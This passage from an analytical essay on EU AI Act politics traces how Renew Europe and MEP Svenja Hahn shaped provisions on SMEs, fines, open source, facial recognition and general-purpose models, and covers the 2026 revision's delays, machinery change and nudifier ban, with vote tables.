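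The fee reduction has limited effect because it applies only when an outside body assesses the system. Among Annex III uses, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems, though it is more common for products such as medical devices. A firm that assesses its own hiring tool pays no assessment fee, and its main costs are staff time, testing and documentation.

Amendment 2381, on standards, may do more for such firms. Technical standards turn the Act's general requirements into specific procedures, and a provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. Large companies can afford to send engineers to the committees that write them. Without help, small firms may end up with procedures that suit companies with compliance departments. Article 62 of the final Act requires member states to facilitate SMEs' participation in writing standards, as Hahn proposed.

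The credit-scoring exception is harder to defend. The Commission exempted credit-scoring systems from the high-risk category if small-scale providers put them into service for their own use. Amendment 3136 extended the exemption to all SMEs and start-ups. A lender with 200 staff could then have used its own scoring system on thousands of applicants without meeting the high-risk requirements.

The exemption for small lenders fits badly with a risk-based approach, because being wrongly refused a loan does a person the same harm whatever the lender's size. Supporters could say that a small lender affects fewer people and that compliance costs might drive it out of the market. Parliament dropped the exemption in 2023, although the Council had kept a version for micro and small firms. The final Act exempts only systems that detect financial fraud.

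The 2026 revision extended some relief to small mid-caps, firms that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. They may now use a simplified form for technical documentation, and the rules on quality management must take account of their size. The revision did not give them free or priority access to national sandboxes.

It also allowed SMEs of any size to use a simplified quality management system, which the 2024 Act had reserved for microenterprises. SMEs with partner or linked enterprises, such as a start-up that a larger company controls, cannot use this option.

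### Fines

The Commission proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for banned practices and for breaches of the data requirements for high-risk systems. Other breaches of the Act's requirements carried a maximum fine of €20 million or 4%.

Amendment 2830, as Parltrack records it, appears to set the maximum fine for banned practices at €20 million or 4% of turnover, with the rate lowered to 3% for SMEs and start-ups. But it kept the words "whichever is higher". Read literally, they defeat the purpose of the lower rate, because €20 million is the higher figure for any company with annual turnover below about €667 million. Hahn presumably meant 3% to be the maximum for an SME, but the amendment did not say so clearly.

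For an SME with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fines for a banned practice would be:

| Version | General limit | Rule for SMEs | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | €30 million or 6% | Higher figure applies | €30 million |
| Hahn, 2022 | €20 million or 4% | 3%, but "whichever is higher" | €20 million literally, €300,000 if 3% is the cap |
| Council, 2022 | €30 million or 6% | 3% | €300,000 |
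| Parliament, 2023 | €40 million or 7% | Higher figure applies | €40 million |
| Final Act, 2024 | €35 million or 7% | Lower figure applies | €700,000 |

No sensible authority would fine such a firm €30 million, three times its turnover, and the Commission's text required member states to consider small firms' economic viability. The maximum still matters to investors and insurers, who have to consider the worst case. Article 99(6) of the final Act addressed this by capping fines for SMEs at the lower of the two figures. This is far better for a small firm than the literal wording of Hahn's amendment, even though the Act's general limit is higher than the Commission's.

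Hahn's Amendment 2848 proposed lowering fines for other breaches to €10 million or 2%, and imposing them only for gross negligence. The October 2022 draft adopted these figures without the negligence condition, citing an EPP amendment and another from Renew alongside Hahn's. Parliament kept the figures for most breaches in 2023, but the final Act set the fines at €15 million or 3%.

Since the 2026 revision, small mid-caps also benefit from the "whichever is lower" rule, but not for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum of €3 million for breaching the high-risk requirements, down from €15 million. Its maximum for a banned practice is still €35 million.

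### The open-source exemption

Developers release open-source software under licences that let anyone use, change and share it. Many are volunteers or small firms, and they often do not know who uses their work. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not exempt them.

Parliament's 2023 text exempted AI components under free and open-source licences unless a provider put them on the market as part of a high-risk system, a banned system or a system with transparency duties. The exemption did not apply to foundation models.

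Article 2(12) of the final Act has a similar rule for whole AI systems. Its practical effect is small, because it does not exempt the systems that have significant duties. An openly licensed spam filter is exempt, but it would have had few duties anyway. A program that ranks job applicants has to meet the high-risk requirements once its provider puts it on the market, even if it is openly licensed.

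The concession for models is more substantial, and the final Act went further than Parliament on this point. Under Article 53(2), providers of open general-purpose models do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for firms that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters, or weights, and information on its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models that pose systemic risk, a category for the most capable ones, do not qualify. Recital 103 also excludes components that developers sell or otherwise monetise, for example through paid technical support.

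Article 25(4) protects a different group, developers who publish tools under an open licence. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must sign an agreement with the system's provider on information and technical access, but these developers are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The exemption became more valuable in 2026, when the revision introduced fines for suppliers that breach the requirement.

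It is unclear which Renew members, if any, pressed for the open-source exemption. An amendment under Hahn's name in the legal affairs committee defined general-purpose applications and described them as "often open source software", but proposed no exemption. Hahn also supported an exemption for research, which would have covered some open-source developers before they released a product. Neither amendment is good evidence that Renew Europe was behind Article 2(12) or Article 53(2), and Hahn did not list open source among the "important successes" of March 2024.

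## Rights, safety and competitiveness in the negotiations and the 2026 revision

Renew Europe's aims conflicted more often over police surveillance, the most capable AI models and the law's deadlines than over help for small firms, where they seldom did. Those three issues also exposed disagreements among the group's members and national parties.

### Facial recognition and predictive policing

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned police from using live facial recognition and other "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for victims of crime such as missing children, to respond to certain threats to life or terrorist threats, and to look for suspects in 32 categories of offence if the maximum sentence was at least three years. A judge or an independent administrative authority had to authorise each use.

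Hahn and Tudorache both wanted to remove the exceptions. Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* contains the same amendments on this point as Hahn's list. Amendments 450 and 451 called for a ban in public places, and 464 and 467 deleted the recital that set out the exceptions. The new sentence on the ban doesn't mention the police, so it would probably also have stopped a shopping centre from identifying visitors by their faces. Amendments 374 and 375 left out systems that only check that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan that opens an office door.

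Both members also signed amendment 443, which banned police systems that use profiling to predict whether someone will offend or reoffend. The Commission had classed such systems as high-risk but allowed them.

The two lists differ on manipulative AI. According to Parltrack, Hahn's amendment 430 covered systems with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour, and protected people made vulnerable by their social or economic situation. Tudorache's amendment 428 still required intent, but added harm to people's rights or to "the values of the Union" to physical and psychological harm. The final Act is closer to Hahn's wording, but so was the Council's 2022 text. Only Tudorache signed amendment 434, which extended the recital on social scoring to cover scores for qualities such as patriotism, and unjustified privileges as well as penalties.

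Hahn's amendment 1286 appears to have opposed the use of AI to scan private messages. In May 2022, the Commission had proposed a separate law that could require messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, and critics feared it would undermine encryption. The final AI Act does not ban such scanning.

Hahn's civil-rights amendments fit easily with her campaign against overregulation, because most of them restrict the state. A ban on police facial recognition costs suppliers some sales, but it creates no paperwork for a company that makes hiring software. Safeguards that protect people from companies are harder for a liberal group to reconcile with opposition to overregulation.

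### What survived in Article 5

Parliament kept the full ban on live facial recognition in June 2023. A last-minute EPP attempt to let police use the technology failed, according to The European Conservative's *Biometric surveillance ban upheld as EU Parliament adopts AI Act*. Parliament then adopted its whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Agence Europe reported. Hahn called the ban "a liberal win" in the statement by Martens-Preiss.

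Digital rights groups were also pleased, with reservations. EDRi, a European network of such groups, called Parliament's position "in many ways a win for fundamental rights" in a statement that EUbusiness (2023) published. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) welcomed the ban on dangerous surveillance but objected that it did not protect migrants at the borders.

The trilogues brought the police exceptions back:

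| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Hahn and Tudorache, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned | Banned, with three narrower exceptions |
| Offences for which police may look for suspects | 32 categories, maximum sentence of at least three years | None | 16 categories, maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Predicting who will offend | High-risk | Banned | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |

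Because of the word "solely" in the last row, police may still use a system that supports a human assessment if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban covers predictions about people, so it generally does not apply to a program that forecasts burglaries by district.

Renew Europe's Karen Melchior describes the outcome more favourably, writing that "we took a stand and closed these loopholes", so that police need a mandate and cannot track everyone indiscriminately. But the Commission's proposal already required authorisation for each use. The final Act did add safeguards, including an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and registration in an EU database. These are improvements, but they fall well short of what Hahn and Tudorache had proposed. Parliament described the result as "limits" on police use in a press release that IEU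 Monitoring (2024) reprinted.

Access Now judged the final law much more harshly than it had judged Parliament's position. In March 2024 it called the Act a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement.

### Who should answer for a general-purpose model

A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model controls only part of its product. It can test how the tool ranks applicants, but it usually can't inspect the model's training data. A law therefore has to divide the duties between the two companies.

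Hahn's amendment 404, which Tudorache did not sign, would have placed most of the requirements on whoever adapted a general-purpose system to a specific use, such as a start-up. That company or person would have become the system's provider. The original developer would have had to meet only the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would also have had to give the new provider "all essential, relevant and reasonably expected information", without compromising its own trade secrets. Amendment 1129 appears to have put the same approach into a new Article 3a.

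A good argument for this division is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer can't assess the risks of every product that others might build on it. But the division could hurt the small firms Hahn wanted to help. The model's developer may be one of the largest companies in the world, while the start-up building on it has to prove that a product it only partly understands meets the high-risk requirements.

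In December 2022, the Council proposed applying high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes. Parliament's 2023 position instead gave foundation models their own duties, including risk reduction, data governance and documentation. These were the "quality standards" that Hahn preferred to a blanket high-risk label. She now accepted far more duties for the original developer than amendment 404 had contained. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was probably a major reason for this change.

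### France and the FDP's ministers

Governments that included Renew member parties then opposed Parliament's approach. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. President Emmanuel Macron's party led the French government. In Germany the FDP governed with the Social Democrats and Greens, and Volker Wissing, the FDP digital minister, argued that the EU should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself.

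Wissing's argument was close to Hahn's 2022 amendment. It conflicted with the position Tudorache was defending in the trilogues, a position Hahn had praised in June.

Competitiveness was the main argument for the three governments' proposal. Techzine reported that they wanted to protect important start-ups in their countries. It also reported that the French model developer Mistral AI had joined France in advocating an Act that relied entirely on voluntary rules. Few European companies could build such models, and supporters feared that binding rules would leave the market to American firms.

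Mistral's later partnership with Microsoft, which included a €15 million investment, made some negotiators suspicious of this argument. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said it had "almost collapsed under the guise of no rules for 'European champions'". Her anger is understandable, but a start-up can need both protection from large competitors and investment from them. Techzine credits the three governments' pressure with the Act's sandboxes, but this is doubtful because the Commission had proposed them in 2021.

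The December 2023 deal kept binding duties. All providers of general-purpose models must supply documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, apart from some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
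- report serious incidents;
- protect the models against theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The three governments got codes of practice, but providers can use them to show that they meet binding duties. The final Act also contains an information duty like the one in Hahn's amendment 404, requiring developers to tell firms that build on their models what the models can and can't do.

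Macron criticised the deal within days, warning that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced. Wissing withheld his support until 30 January 2024, and France held out until the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Renew Europe wrote in *AI Act Parliament approves landmark deal for world's first horizontal AI laws* (2024) that it had "worked relentlessly" for the Act's protections. Its negotiators can fairly claim a share of the credit for the rules on general-purpose models, which they won despite resistance from ministers from two of the group's most important member parties.

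### Hahn's abstention

Hahn abstained in the vote on the final Act on 13 March 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024). The group published her list of "important successes" the same day.

All five FDP members abstained, six weeks after the German government approved the text. Engin Eroglu of Germany's Free Voters and Yana Toom of Estonia's Centre Party also abstained. Abir Al-Sahlani and Emma Wiesner of Sweden's Centre Party voted against.

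The roll call does not record why Hahn abstained. She had complained that the Act restricted innovation too much and police surveillance too little, and either complaint could explain her abstention. Whatever her reason, her list of successes was not an endorsement of the law as a whole.

### The negotiators of the 2026 revision

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, together with changes to data and privacy law. Renew Europe's members already differed in emphasis in the group's first response, *Digital Omnibus* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2025). Hahn said the package must "cut red tape", but also mentioned citizens' rights. Fabienne Keller, a French member who coordinated the group's work on civil liberties, supported simplification but warned that some provisions would weaken privacy and lead to more discriminatory processing. Her concerns were mainly about the GDPR, so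 they do not show that she opposed the changes to the AI Act.

Michael McNamara, Renew's Irish co-rapporteur, led for the civil liberties committee, so Renew held one of the two leading positions, as it had with Tudorache. Hahn negotiated for the group in the internal market committee.

The co-rapporteurs' first draft made only minor changes to the Commission's proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*. Other members then reopened the older disputes. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reported disagreements over how broad the high-risk category should be, how to treat industrial AI and when the rules should apply.

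In its position of March 2026, adopted by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, Parliament opposed the Commission on some points (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Commission wanted to abolish registration for systems that providers had exempted from the high-risk category. Members kept registration but simplified it, because the public and the authorities needed to know about these systems (European Parliament, 2026). They also kept companies' duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, which the Commission wanted to replace with encouragement from governments. Both changes remained in the final text.

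### New dates for high-risk systems

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements as follows:

| High-risk systems | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the revision | Time after the Act entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 40 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 48 months |

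Hahn apparently wanted a long delay from the start. Her amendment 3001 of 2022 appears to have proposed moving the law's general date of application from 24 to 48 months after entry into force. That would have been August 2028, the same month as the new date for products and eight months after the new date for hiring tools.

But a general delay would have been much broader than the 2026 revision. The Commission's proposal set no earlier date for the bans on certain practices, so the delay would also have postponed them, including the ban Hahn wanted on police use of facial recognition. Under the final Act, the original bans have applied since February 2025, and the revision did not suspend them.

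The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the revision that a provider may keep selling a type of system without meeting the high-risk requirements if it was already on the market before the deadline and its design doesn't change significantly. For example, a company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers after the deadline. The 2024 Act had a similar rule, but the later deadline lets more systems benefit from it.

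### Machinery

A factory robot may have an AI camera that stops its arm when a worker comes too close. Under the 2024 Act, the manufacturer could have had to follow both the AI Act's high-risk requirements and the EU's machinery regulation. The revision moves machinery to a different part of the Act, so only a few of the Act's provisions apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

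In Renew Europe's statement on the deal, *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to “nudifiers”*, Rolland-Calligaro (2026) wrote that machinery would be outside the AI Act "altogether". This overstates the change. If the Commission does its job properly, robot manufacturers will still have to meet comparable safety requirements, but under one law instead of two.

Hahn welcomed the end of "unnecessary double regulation" and said that Renew had wanted the same solution for more sectors, which the member states had refused. She may still get part of this, as the revision requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it can limit the AI Act's requirements for other products because existing product laws offer at least equal protection. This is narrower than removing a whole sector, since the overall level of protection must not fall.

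Kiorri's *The EU simplified its toughest AI law* reported that companies such as Siemens and ASML had lobbied hard for the machinery change. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called it "a first step into fragmenting AI regulation". He is concerned that each industry will now ask for its own rules, and Hahn's wish to remove more sectors suggests he has a point. The manufacturers' complaint about duplicate procedures is also reasonable. Much depends on whether the Commission's new machinery requirements are as strict as the ones they replace.

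### The ban on "nudifiers"

The revision also added a ban on "nudifiers", AI tools that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links it to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

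A provider breaks the rule in either of two cases:

1. It releases a system that is intended to produce such material.
2. It releases a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without major technical changes, and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

A user breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. An image generator is legal if its provider has effective safeguards and fixes them when people find ways around them.

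Rolland-Calligaro says that Renew tabled the amendment and, correctly, that the Commission's proposal had contained no such ban. The first claim comes from the group itself, and Parliament's large majority in March shows that support extended well beyond Renew. Even so, the ban is better evidence of the group's commitment to rights than the police amendments of 2022, because it imposes a duty on companies. Providers of general image generators have to pay for safeguards even if they never intended anyone to make such images.

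### Deregulation or late standards

Rolland-Calligaro wrote that the revision "does not lower the bar" for protection but raises it. The revision does raise protection against nudifiers, but Rolland-Calligaro mentioned only a delay of "3 to 4 months" for duties such as labelling AI-generated content, and left out the 16-month delay for hiring tools and other Annex III systems. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program in early 2027 will not have the protection the 2024 Act promised.

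Kiorri reported that some critics saw the revision as "quiet deregulation" and a concession to large technology companies. They could point to the delay, the machinery change and the narrower definition of a safety component. Lagodinsky was more moderate, saying he could accept the agreement and did not consider it a catastrophe, but that legislators could not keep reopening the law.

Supporters reply that companies could not reasonably comply on time. The revision's recitals state that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Without standards, a provider has to work out for itself what a requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy means, and a small firm may guess or delay its product.

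The late standards are a convincing reason for some delay, but they don't explain why machinery needed separate rules. They also can't have been Hahn's reason for wanting more time in 2022, when nobody knew they would be late. She seems to have seen more time as part of a lighter law from the beginning.

### The votes on the Act and its revision

Parliament approved the revision on 16 June 2026 with a smaller majority than it had given the Act. The member states adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions. The 2024 figures come from European Parliament data, and the 2026 figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

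| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | Revision, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
| Social Democrats | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew Europe | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
| Greens/EFA | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| All members | 523–46–49 | 423–57–174 |

Renew was a little more divided over the revision than over the Act. Most of its abstentions in 2024 came from the FDP, but in 2026 they came largely from its French members (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI Omnibus*). Across all groups, 57 of the 73 French members who took part in the vote abstained, including most French Socialists. The French abstentions therefore probably had more to do with national politics than with a dispute among liberals about how strictly to regulate AI.
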